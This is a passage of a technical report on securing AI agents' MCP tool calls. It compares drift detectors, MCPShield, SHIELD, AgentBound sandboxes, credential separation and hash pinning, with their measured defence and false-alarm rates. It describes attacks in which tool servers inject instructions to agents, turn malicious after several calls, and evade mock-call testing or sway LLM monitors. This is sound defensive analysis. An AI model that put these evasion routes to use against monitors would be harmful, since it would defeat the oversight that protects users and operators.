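Some detectors infer a tool's action class from its name instead of observing what it does. *Drift Detection*, a documentation page for software that filters agents' tool calls, describes one that matches each tool's name against patterns and classifies the call as read, write, delete or admin. The detector also looks for keywords in the session's stated purpose. A purpose containing "analyze" permits only reading, while one containing "update" also permits writing. If a call goes beyond what the purpose permits, the detector records an anomaly.

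By default, the call still proceeds, so administrators can learn what is normal before they switch to blocking. After five anomalies, the agent's trust level drops by one, and only an operator can restore it. A monitor that records real effects could use the same gradual responses.

The method takes little compute, works before the call runs, and covers remote servers. It compares an agent's calls with the agent's task, so it can catch an agent that calls `delete_file` when it was supposed to summarise a report. But it can't catch a tool that exceeds its own declaration, because the tool's name is part of that declaration and comes from the same author as `readOnlyHint`. A detector of this kind would presumably classify all 201 calls to `search_notes` as reading, including the one that started a shell.

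Keywords in the purpose also cause errors. In the documentation's example, a session is meant to "read and manage servers", and the word "manage" puts it in the admin tier, where every type of call is allowed. If the purpose contains none of the keywords, the detector doesn't check the session.

Names also affect which tools get tested. Tan and colleagues' program chooses tools to call partly by name, and skips those whose name or description suggests deleting, writing or running something. This precaution is sensible, but it can't protect the tester from a destructive tool with a harmless name. The researchers advise adding an operating-system sandbox for untrusted servers that run directly on the machine.

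A tool's name is more useful for finding contradictions within its definition. If a server labels a tool called `delete_record` as read-only, the mismatch is a reason to distrust the label before the client calls the tool.

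## How well does runtime detection work in tests?

A detector can miss a hostile tool or flag a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues measured both errors for MCPShield, a program they published in February 2026 that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. MCPShield records effects and compares them with a baseline, much as described above, but a language model makes most of the judgements.

### How MCPShield checks a server

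Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield makes mock calls. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input schema and invents arguments that fit the schema and contain none of the user's data. MCPShield sends these calls, by default four per tool, and the model judges each result. Its verdict is "deny" if the result contains malicious text or conflicts with the tool's definition. MCPShield then calculates a deny score for the whole server:

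`S_deny(T) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₖ 1[s(dᵢ, Cᵢₖ) = deny]`

T is the server's set of tools, dᵢ is the definition of tool i, Cᵢₖ is the record of that tool's k-th mock call, s is the model's verdict, and N is the total number of mock calls. The bracket equals 1 when the verdict is "deny" and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of mock calls that the model judged bad. In the tests, MCPShield rejected servers that scored above 0.5.

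An average over all tools can hide a single bad one. If a server has five tools, each given four mock calls, and one tool fails all four, the score is 4/20, or 0.2, and the server passes. Only MCPShield's second step, which asks the model for an overall verdict based on all the definitions and results, could then catch the bad tool.

Real calls run in a guarded environment with a list of permitted files and network addresses. The guard blocks anything outside the list and records effects such as file writes, new processes and outgoing requests. A violation ends the call. If the list isn't enough to decide a case, the model assesses whether the recorded effects look suspicious, for example because the tool read a sensitive file it didn't need.

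The last check looks for drift across calls. The first five calls serve as the baseline. After every third call from then on, MCPShield asks the model to compare recent behaviour with the baseline and score the drift from 1 to 5. The model has to support its score with signals from a fixed list of eleven. The right-hand column relates these signals to the four action classes.

| Drift signals | Action class |
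|---|---|
| `file_write` | write |
| `process_spawn` | execute |
| `new_domain`, `new_ip_connect` | network |
| `file_read_sensitive` | read |
| `manifest_change`, `tool_count_change` | none (the definitions changed) |
| `output_shift`, `error_spike`, `api_key_request`, `output_instruction` | none (the replies changed) |

The prompt tells the model that changes alone are not malicious and that it should give a high score only if a change conflicts with the tool's description or has a risky side effect. This is sensible because servers often change what they advertise. But *Same Name, Different Server* found that silent changes tripled the odds of a high-severity security finding, so a change is still weak evidence of a problem.

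### Results on 76 malicious servers

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with six language models on six suites of attacks. The defence rate is the share of malicious servers that fail to cause the intended harm. The percentages below are averages over the six models.

| Suite | Malicious servers | Example of an attack | Without MCPShield | With MCPShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSecBench | 12 | a substitute tool that falsifies a file check | 2.8% | 95.4% |
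| MCPSafetyBench | 18 | a description that induces the agent to run commands | 12.5% | 93.8% |
| DemonAgent | 10 | encoded replies and files left on the machine | 5.0% | 95.3% |
| Adaptive Attack | 10 | text meant to sway the monitor, with covert file operations | 8.3% | 100% |
| MCP-Artifact | 10 | a weather tool that shifts the temperature | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| Rug Pull Attack | 16 | a server that turns malicious after several calls | 0% | 89.8% |

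The average defence rate rose from 10.05% to 95.30%. Several of the attacks involve no change of action class (a weather tool that reports the wrong temperature is still only reading), so these figures don't measure how often action-class escalation is detected.

The rug pulls are the closest match. In the example that Zhou and colleagues describe, a server offers weather alerts and forecasts, then switches to malicious versions of its tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call, while the definitions that the agent sees stay harmless. Without MCPShield, all of these attacks succeeded against every model. With it, the average defence rate ranged from 78.54% for Kimi-K2 to 97.50% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the worst single run, with Kimi-K2, stopped 68.75% of the attacks. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the suite has only 16 attack patterns, so each pattern changes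 a run's defence rate by about 6 percentage points.

### Which check caught the rug pulls?

Zhou and colleagues also report which check stopped each attack. These are the shares for the rug pulls.

| Model | Mock calls | Guarded execution | Comparison with baseline | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.00% | 35.00% | 1.43% | 91.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.59% | 54.16% | 26.73% | 95.48% |
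| Kimi-K2 | 2.43% | 58.26% | 17.85% | 78.54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.75% | 46.25% | 17.50% | 97.50% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 22.38% | 43.57% | 17.79% | 83.74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.75% | 45.00% | 25.00% | 92.19% |

(For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, the three shares add up to slightly more than the reported total.)

Mock calls missed many rug pulls, as expected, since a server that behaves well until at least its fifth call should pass a short trial. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why mock calls caught any. The mock calls may have counted towards the number that triggers the malicious behaviour, or the model may have flagged something in the definitions. A general tendency to reject servers can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini caught the most rug pulls with mock calls and rarely rejected a harmless server.

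Guarded execution accounted for most of the remaining catches with every model. Some of these were enforcement more than detection, because the researchers permitted four domains for this suite and a tool that contacted any other address broke the rule, regardless of its definition. Outside a test, somebody has to decide which addresses each tool needs. MCPShield can use the model for this, but the model then has to infer a tool's legitimate needs partly from information that the server supplies.

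The baseline comparison's figures probably understate what it could catch alone. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, point out that Zhou and colleagues credited each stage with its catches but never reran the test with a stage switched off. If the guard stopped an attack, the later comparison had no chance to catch it. Anyone who wants to monitor a tool without a guard would need the comparison's results with the guard off.

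The comparison is also slow. If the count starts when the baseline is complete, the checks come after calls 8, 11 and 14. A tool that becomes hostile on call 9 can then make three hostile calls before the next check. Each test session had at most 15 calls, so the tests didn't cover a tool that waits until call 200 to become hostile.

### How many alarms would be right?

On benign servers, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the model. Each figure covers five runs.

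| Model | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.35% | 0% | 5.88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.21% | 0% | 8.33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.53% | 0% | 11.76% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 12.06% | 0% | 23.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.82% | 11.76% | 23.53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.41% | 17.65% | 35.29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MCPShield's defence rate doesn't come from refusing too much. That is plausible for the first three models, but Qwen3-235B rejected more than a quarter of the harmless servers. With that model, someone installing 20 harmless servers could expect about six rejections.

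What an alarm means also depends on how common malicious servers are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 servers are malicious. This 1% is an assumption, not a measurement. The calculation uses each model's defence rate for rug pulls:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| malicious servers flagged, out of 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| benign servers flagged, out of 990 | 23.3 | 291.2 |
| total alarms | 32.4 | 300.4 |
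| share of alarms that are right | 28% | 3% |

The two models catch almost the same number of malicious servers, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from false alarms. If 1% of servers are malicious, a server flagged by GPT-4o-mini has a 28% chance of being malicious, which justifies a closer look but hardly an automatic ban. With Qwen3-235B the chance is only 3%, and a person would have to examine about 33 flagged servers to find one malicious one. If 10% of servers were malicious, the chances would be 81% with GPT-4o-mini and 26% with Qwen3-235B.

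Even the better figure is uncertain. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test used 17 benign servers. In that case, 2.35% means 2 false alarms in 85 checks. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 8.2%, so the share of correct alarms could be from 10% to 76%. The true uncertainty is larger because repeated checks of the same 17 servers aren't independent.

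### Judges, mock calls and remote servers

A hostile server can put text in its replies to sway the model that judges it. The Adaptive Attack suite tests this, and none of its replies got past MCPShield. This is encouraging, but the suite has only ten servers, and Zhou and colleagues still list better resistance to adaptive attackers as future work.

Tools may also behave differently during tests. The same suite includes a server that carries out its covert file operations and connections only outside mock calls. With GPT-4o-mini, mock calls caught 38% of the suite's attacks and guarded execution caught the other 62%. A clean result from mock calls is therefore weak evidence unless the real calls are also monitored.

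The test covered only user-hosted servers, where MCPShield can record effects. According to Zhou and colleagues, the mock calls also use roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the server normally does. That may be acceptable for a server in daily use, but not for one that the agent calls once.

### A baseline of replies, tested with newer models

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was already an old model, but attacks also succeed against newer models that have no such defence. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In each of its 360 tasks, a server replies honestly for a number of calls and then starts to manipulate its replies. Without a defence, 69.5% of the attacks that reached the agent succeeded. The rate was 60.2% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Claude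 Opus 4.8.

The SHIELD detector (a separate program from MCPShield) learns from early calls which fields a reply normally contains, how many records it returns and what range its numbers fall in, then blocks replies that differ too much. It reduced the attack success rate to 42.7%. SHIELD worked best where the manipulation left a visible trace, such as a missing field. It did badly when the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or project, because such a reply looks normal. Those attacks still succeeded 74.0% of the time, down from 90.6%.

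These results show how much a baseline can help when a monitor sees only replies, but they don't measure action-class escalation. All the tasks mainly involve reading, and SHIELD doesn't record effects on the machine.

SHIELD's false-alarm rate of 7.7%, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe as low, is per call, while MCPShield's is per server. If errors were independent, a session of 15 harmless calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923¹⁵), so an agent working unattended would often stop for no reason.

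They also point out that an attack is easier to spot if the attacker waits until the user trusts the server, because the monitor then has a clean baseline to compare against. An attacker who starts at once may corrupt that baseline.

### Do system calls improve detection?

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of record for the same attacks. The first contains the tool definitions, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript, and the second contains system calls, about 3,500 events per session. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions, each in a fresh container with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Some attacks came from 31 real MCP servers to which they had added malicious code, and others came from planted files, web pages or prompts.

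Ten detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack session above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reported scores are averages over the ten detectors, which had been given examples of each type of attack beforehand.

| Attack | Definitions, prompt and transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
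| reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| running injected shell commands | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

The first row is the strongest evidence here for recording a tool's effects. Neither the credential read nor the log write appears in the transcript, so detectors without access to system calls did little better than guessing. In the last row, the attack is only text and leaves no distinctive system calls.

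A record of effects still needs interpretation, because harmless sessions also started programs, searched folders and contacted outside hosts. The typical harmless session and the typical attack looked alike on the system-call measures that mattered most. The default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux servers, scored only 0.572 on attack types held out from training. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, reached 0.850 on such attacks with both records, and a small language model trained for the task reached 0.922 with system calls alone.

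An alarm for every new process or connection would therefore be nearly useless for agents. Comparing a tool's effects with its declarations could help, but King and colleagues didn't test that rule. Their numeric measures count events regardless of whether the tool had declared them.

When the researchers also counted sessions as attacks if malicious code was present but had caused no detectable harm, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18, because a monitor of effects can hardly detect code that hasn't acted yet. The researchers also tried their detectors on 592 sessions with a different model and agent program. One detector dropped to an AUROC of 0.662 because it relied on the number of files in the temporary folder. The first agent program wrote cache files there in every session, but 57% of the new sessions had none. Owners should test a detector with the agent program it will monitor before using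 it.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

MCPShield let through about 5% of attacks and SHIELD let through 42.7%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different attacks, models and records. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six published MCP defences, including MCPShield, without rerunning them, and found that no two had comparable figures.

CASCADE's developers audited their own detector, which searches text for planted instructions and can allow a request, refuse it or refer it to a person. One configuration referred 68.5% of all requests to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 1.51% if only refusals count as alarms, and 11.70% if referrals count too. If a monitor of tool effects sometimes only asks the user, its false-alarm rate also means little unless it is clear whether asking counts as an alarm.

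*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that another program, MCPSafetyScanner, often raised false alarms by taking ordinary access to files or processes as evidence that a server was compromised.

Independent tests are more informative than these self-reported rates, but few exist. In one, Aun and colleagues tested Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic and found that, even with its kernel controls on, it had the same gap as a plain list of permitted hosts.

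## Can a declared class be enforced instead of only checked?

When `search_notes` tries to write a file, an enforcement mechanism makes the write fail, whereas a detector only reports it after it has happened. If the mechanism controls every effect the tool could have, the tool can never act outside its declared class, and nobody has to judge whether an alarm is right. MCPShield's guarded execution worked partly this way, because it blocked access to anything outside a list of permitted files and addresses.

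### What a monitor can enforce

The limits of enforcement were a research topic long before agents existed. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and end it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

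- A single run is enough to judge whether that run breaks the rule.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

The rule "never writes" meets all three conditions. Suppose a run of `search_notes` consists of the steps open, read, read, write. The fourth step breaks the rule whatever happens in other runs or later in this one, so a monitor that detects the step before it executes can block it. The rule "eventually returns an answer" fails the third condition, because a tool that has run for an hour without answering might still do so.

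Beyond those conditions, enforcement in practice requires a monitor that can detect every operation that counts as a write, that the program can't tamper with, and that can stop the program. A client can't stop code running on someone else's server.

Monitoring every operation is hard. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the monitor must cover them all to enforce the rule. For example, Linux's io_uring interface lets a program open files and make connections through a shared queue, so a monitor that watches only the usual system calls misses these operations.

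Whether a monitor can block an action also depends on where it attaches. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that an eBPF program attached to a Linux security hook, called an LSM hook, can deny an action or kill the process. At other attachment points, such as tracepoints, an eBPF program can only observe the action and raise an alert.

### Why not check the code beforehand?

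A check of the code before the tool runs would make a monitor unnecessary, but no procedure can do this for every program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. The same argument applies to writing anything at all:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell from the code whether a program will ever write.
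2. Take any program P that contains no writes, and build a tool that runs P to its end and then writes one line.
3. This tool writes if and only if P ends.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether P ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

A monitor escapes the problem because it doesn't have to predict anything. It waits until the tool is about to write.

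The proof covers all possible programs, but many real ones are easy to decide. A function that only adds two numbers, for example, clearly never writes. A checker can also be sure of never accepting a harmful program if it rejects every program it can't prove harmless, such as any with a file-writing call in its code. It would then reject some tools that never execute that call. There is no such guarantee for DCIChecker's language model, so it can miss real problems as well as report false ones.

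Hamlen and colleagues point out two advantages of checking code before it runs. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds the fault before any work has begun. A monitor may interrupt a task halfway through, and someone then has to undo the part already done.

### Why a monitor can't rule out leaks

"Never leaks information" is not a safety property, because a single run may not be enough to reveal a violation. Suppose `get_weather` can read the user's notes, and requests the forecast for "New York" if they mention a merger and for "New York City" if they don't. The forecast is the same, but whoever runs the forecasting service learns whether the notes mention a merger. A monitor that watches one run has only one ordinary-looking request to check. Detecting the leak would require comparing that request with what the tool would have sent if the notes had been different.

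Schneider shows that a monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents some leaks. His example forbids sending any message after reading a file, and it needs only two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| no file read yet | allowed, and the state changes to "file read" | allowed |
| file read | allowed | refused |

This would stop the merger leak, but it would also stop a legitimate weather tool that reads its own settings file before fetching a forecast.

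Another approach is to keep the secret away from the program. Hamlen and colleagues describe a file whose existence must stay hidden. No monitor can enforce this, but a system that modifies the program before it runs can omit the file from every directory listing. A sandbox that never gives the tool access to the file's folder has much the same effect without changing the tool's code.

Aun and colleagues extend this idea to tools that need secrets. Their system, germline execution, runs each call in temporary copies of the tool. The copy that contacts a given host receives only the data that host is allowed to see, so hostile code in it has nothing else to send. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences they tested. Someone has to label the data and decide which data each host is allowed to see. The system also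 doesn't prevent harm that involves no secret, such as a command to delete a record.

### Limits for each action class

For ordinary use, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine. The file system should be read-only except for named folders, and the server should be able to connect only to approved addresses. It should inherit none of the host's passwords or environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). The auditing program by Huang and colleagues sorts what it finds in a server's code and tool definitions into categories such as `file_write` and `command_exec`, then recommends matching restrictions of this kind.

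**Writing to files.** A mount makes a folder on the user's machine visible inside the container. If the mount is read-only, the kernel blocks every attempt to change a file there, no matter which tool, library or planted argument caused it. The overwriting flaw in `git_diff` could not have damaged files on such a mount. But a tool can still read everything in the folder and send write requests to a database or web service. A tool like `search_notes` also needs to store its index, so the user has to grant it one writable folder.

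**Writing to a database.** If a tool connects through a read-only account, the database rejects changes however the query is worded. The PostgreSQL server's read-only transaction failed because a query could end it, but a query cannot give the account permissions that its owner withheld. One gap is that a PostgreSQL administrator can define functions that run with their owner's permissions, so a read-only account can still write if it is allowed to call a function that does.

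**Starting programs.** Once a server is running, Linux can block it from making the system call that starts another program. This would stop a reverse shell that launches a command line, but not a Python server that downloads text and runs it as code inside its own process, because no new program starts. A tool can also use a program that is already running, such as a container manager, to start something for it. The block can't be applied to a server that has to run Git.

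**Using the network.** A local MCP server exchanges messages with its client through standard input and output, so it can work without network access. Removing that access blocks every direct connection, but the tool can still put private text in its reply, and the agent may pass that text to another tool that has a connection. Tools that need the web require a list of permitted hosts, but the list doesn't limit what they send to those hosts.

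**Changing records in an outside service.** If the tool's credential allows only reading, the service refuses changes. This is the only limit here that works equally well for a remote tool, because the service checks the credential wherever the request comes from. This limit doesn't restrict what the tool reads, and it fails if the tool can find a stronger credential elsewhere on the machine.

### AgentBound's manifest

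Someone has to decide what these limits allow each server to do. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) follows the Android model, in which an app lists the permissions it needs and the operating system enforces the list. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the version described here in July 2026.

An MCP server under AgentBound comes with a manifest, a file with a short description and a list of capabilities. The vocabulary has 18 capabilities, which the researchers derived from Android's permissions and then adapted to desktop computers. They match the four action classes fairly well:

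| Closest action class | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| read | read files, environment variables or the clipboard |
| write | write files, delete files, set environment variables, write to the clipboard |
| execute | run commands, manage other processes |
| network | make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth |
| none | camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture, location, notifications |

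Unlike MCP's four hints, this list has an entry for starting programs, but the entry is very broad. Bühler and colleagues found servers that control a connected phone through a debugging program and can, for example, make calls. The manifest lists all of this as permission to run commands.

The manifest is also a contract in the MCP maintainers' sense, because the sandbox enforces it. A server whose manifest omits network access can't get any. But the server's developer writes the manifest, and a malicious developer can request more access. Such a request would hardly stand out, since the researchers found that 83.1% of 296 popular servers need outgoing connections and 74.1% need to read files.

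### How well does software write the manifests?

Since existing servers have no manifests, Bühler and colleagues built a program to write them. GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation five times and drafts a manifest each time, giving a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merges the five drafts, and the program rejects any capability outside the vocabulary. The researchers ran the program twice on 296 of the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. The two runs cost $99.25 in total.

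The 80.9% accuracy figure is based on very few answers. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't reply. The published percentages imply that 17 developers accepted their manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it, so the 80.9% is 17 out of 21. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 95%, and the developers who replied may not be typical. They also report 100% recall because no developer named a missing capability, but that would include any developer who approved the list after only glancing at it.

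The rejections and comments were useful. One developer objected that the server needed only particular environment variables, not all. Another explained that the server never read local files, because it worked only with web services.

A second test compared the generated manifests with manifests written by people. Two of the researchers each spent eight hours reading the code and documentation of 24 servers and writing the manifests by hand. The comparison covered 17 capabilities for each of the 48 servers, or 816 yes-or-no decisions. (The published vocabulary has 18 entries, and the researchers don't explain the difference.) The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 decisions, or 96.4%.

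This figure makes the program look better than it is, because most decisions are easy. Hardly any server uses a microphone, for example, so leaving the microphone out is nearly always right. A fixed manifest that listed outgoing connections, environment variables and file reading for every server could score about 93%, if the 48 servers resemble the 296 and the rarer capabilities are ignored. A more informative result is that the program's manifest exactly matched the person's for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58%.

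Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the person had listed and the program had left out. The other six were capabilities that only the program had listed. Omissions are safer than additions, because a missing permission makes a tool fail visibly while an extra one goes unnoticed. Omissions could still undermine the sandbox if users respond to the failures by granting every permission. No second person checked any of the 48 manifests, so some of the disagreements may be the researchers' mistakes.

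### How AgentBound enforces a manifest

AgentBound's sandbox puts each server in its own Docker container, which requires no change to the server's code. The process has five steps:

1. The agent reads the manifest and asks the user to make each capability specific, such as read-only access to one folder or a connection to one address.
2. The sandbox creates a container with only those folders and environment variables.
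3. It downloads and installs the server's package.
4. It looks up the numerical addresses of the permitted hosts, opens the firewall for them and blocks all other traffic.
5. The server runs within these limits.

The third step is a weakness because the firewall closes only after installation, and the npm worms described earlier ran their code during installation. Such code could presumably send out whatever the user had already shared with the container. Installing the package in a separate container without the user's data would avoid this. The fourth step is also imprecise, because several websites can share one IP address and the firewall would allow them all.

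Bühler and colleagues implemented detailed control over files, environment variables and the network. They left the remaining capabilities, including running commands, to mechanisms that depend on the operating system. A shell that starts inside the container is still confined to the files and hosts the container can access.

### AgentBound against malicious servers

The first test used a server that the researchers had written to steal a private key. Without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

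They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their description, the sandbox stopped the attacks of eight servers, failed to stop those of five, and had mixed results with one that combined several attacks.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a maps server and a weather server that switch to another web address | stopped | the new address wasn't on the list |
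| a tool description that changes after the third call and tells the agent to read system settings | stopped | the container had no access to those files |
| a clock tool whose description redirects cryptocurrency transfers | not stopped | the transfer tool used a permitted connection |
| a chat server open to SQL injection | not stopped | the server needed its database |

The first two rows are close to action-class escalation, and the sandbox handled them without recognising an attack. In the other two, the harmful act used only permissions the server legitimately needed.

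The results depend on tight manifests. The researchers wrote some by hand and checked the rest, and a single tester who knew the experiment's purpose granted the permissions. The tests show that the container enforces a good manifest, but not whether ordinary users would insist on one.

Sandboxing added little overhead. It delayed server startup by about 90 to 430 milliseconds, depending on the server and the machine, not counting installation. After startup, each operation took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

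Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released in May 2026, does a similar job with eBPF. It sets kernel-level rules for files, programs and network destinations, and can reapply them for each call. Aun and colleagues ran it in seven configurations. A direct transfer to an unlisted host succeeded every time in the three configurations without the kernel controls and never in the four with them. Rules that act only on messages between client and server can't stop a connection that the tool opens by itself.

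### One sandbox around several tools

AgentBound draws its boundary around a server, but MCP's annotations describe single tools. If one server offers `search_notes`, which declares {read}, and `edit_notes`, which declares {read, write}, the sandbox has to allow everything that either tool needs:

`U = D₁ ∪ D₂ = {read, write}`

The sandbox then can't stop `search_notes` from writing, because write is in U. In general, it won't block tool i from using any class in U \ Dᵢ. This affects many servers, since Bühler and colleagues found that 49.3% of the popular ones need to write files.

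Shen and colleagues describe servers that request more permissions with each new feature but never give any back when a feature is removed, so their unneeded permissions tend to grow over time. They also note that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all the tools the agent has loaded.

Limits set for a whole tool can still be too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes agents that move from listing files to deleting them under the same tool permission, and calls this "effect escalation". MCP provides no way to limit a user's consent to particular arguments or to withdraw it later. Even a separate sandbox for a tool such as `execute_sql` would have to permit writing.

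The obvious solution is to run the read-only tools separately from the tools that write. A user could start the notes server twice, once with the notes folder mounted read-only and once with it writable, and let the agent call `search_notes` only on the read-only copy. `search_notes` would then be unable to change a note, even if both copies contained the same faulty code. However, the user would have to start and configure a second process, which would use more memory. The two copies also would not share data in memory, so a search might miss an edit until the read-only copy rereads the files.

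Isolating every call is slower. The delays that Aun and colleagues report imply that a fresh process for each call took roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds. Germline execution needs 10 to 49 milliseconds when a single copy handles the call, because it duplicates a process that is already loaded. That is short compared with the seconds a language model may take to respond. Isolation is a more serious problem for tools that keep information in memory between calls, since each new copy starts without that information.

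Enforcing separate limits also requires a way to choose them. The program in *My Credentials, Please* uses each tool's description and the server's configuration to infer which files the tool should be able to reach, then tests whether hostile arguments get past that limit. If the description is vague, the inferred limit will be uncertain.

### Separate credentials

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes ETDI, a proposal to give each tool its own token with rights such as read-only access. A service could then refuse a write that arrives with the read-only token for `search_notes`.

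Separate tokens work against a careless tool but are much weaker against a malicious one. If two tools run in the same process, code in one can usually find the other's token in memory and use it. Each tool therefore needs its own process, or a trusted program outside the server needs to hold the tokens and attach the right one to each request.

Current practice is far from this kind of enforcement. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server usually holds the credentials itself, so the services behind it receive only the server's identity and can't identify which agent requested an operation. The paper found that 2,846 of the 6,137 servers it examined (46.4%) handled authorisation insecurely, for example by reusing one caller's approval for everyone who called later. That figure concerns confusion between callers, not escalation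 by tools, but a server that never checks who is calling is unlikely to restrict each of its tools individually.

### Controls at the gateway and the service

Companies often can't sandbox a tool because someone else runs it, but they can still control which calls reach it and what its credential allows.

GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on in March 2026, makes its MCP server offer only reading tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call it the closest thing in production to filtering tools by their annotations. The mode prevents an agent from merging code by mistake, because the merging tool is unavailable. But if a reading tool had a flaw that let it write, and the user's token allowed writing, GitHub would still accept the change. Combining the mode with a read-only token prevents this, because GitHub would then reject the write.

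Cloudflare, a company that runs network services, built a control called WriteGuard for its own MCP servers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, report that the company had 27 such servers, all of which began as read-only. When employees asked for tools that could act, Cloudflare decided against relying on controls in the client, because these differ between programs and users can switch them off. WriteGuard assigns every tool to one of four risk tiers:

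| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| read only | viewing a proposed code change |
| minimal impact | marking a notification as read |
| contained write | commenting on the change |
| critical | merging the change |

On Cloudflare's GitLab server, which manages code, WriteGuard lets requests to view a change through unmodified. It labels each comment as written by an agent and records who was behind the agent. Merging usually triggers a deployment at Cloudflare, so the company has disabled the merging tool for agents. If an agent calls it anyway, WriteGuard logs the attempt and blocks the call before any of the tool's code runs.

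This solves the granularity problem for the agent's requests, since three tools on one server get three different treatments, but not for the tools' code. The company's staff set each tier in a configuration file, and nothing in Roe-Meschke and Johnson's account suggests that WriteGuard compares the tier with what the tool does. A tool in the read-only tier that secretly wrote would get the least scrutiny. The write might well succeed, because Cloudflare's agents work with the permissions of the employee they act for. If an employee may edit a record, so may every tool that uses their login. Cloudflare chose this to avoid managing a second set of accounts. WriteGuard was still in private beta for outside customers when Roe-Meschke and Johnson described it.

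These controls can be combined without weakening one another. Schneider shows that several monitors watching the same program together enforce all of their rules. A company could have the gateway block `merge_mr`, give the reading tools a token that can't write, and run its own tools in a container that can reach only a short list of hosts. A faulty reading tool would then have to get past both the gateway and the token's limits to write. The company can't put a remote tool in a container, and it has no technical means of stopping the tool's operator from keeping a copy of everything the agent sends.

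## How can a declaration stay true when the tool can change?

A container restricts a tool the same way before and after an update, but most declarations aren't enforced by one. When a user approves `search_notes` as read-only, the approval is based on one definition and one version of the code, and the tool's developer can replace either the next day.

### Pinning, step by step

The usual safeguard is pinning, in which the client stores a hash of what the user approved and refuses anything that differs. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different value. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that sits between agents and MCP servers, describes a check of this kind:

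1. The gateway receives a tool's definition from the server.
2. It calculates one SHA-256 hash of the description and another of the input schema. It first puts the schema into a standard form, so that reordering the fields doesn't matter.
3. It stores both hashes with the names of the tool and the server and the time of registration.
4. When the server registers the tool again, or during a periodic scan, the gateway recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.
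5. If either hash differs, it reports a rug pull at the highest severity.

A stricter client would also withhold the tool until the user had compared the old and new text.

The hashes don't cover annotations. A server can change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without changing either hash, so a client that relies on the hints should hash the whole definition. Even then, matching hashes prove only that the definition hasn't changed, not that its labels were accurate when it was pinned.

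A version lock applies the same idea to code by fixing the exact version of the server's package. A stricter lock also stores hashes of the package and every dependency. A behavioural check compares what the tool does or returns with an earlier record, without using text or versions.

| What changes | Hash of the definition | Version lock | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| description | detects it | blocks it if the text is part of a local package | misses it unless behaviour also changes |
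| annotation | detects it only if the hash includes annotations | blocks it if the annotation is part of a local package | misses the edit, but can contradict the new label |
| local code | misses it | blocks it | detects it if a call triggers the new behaviour |
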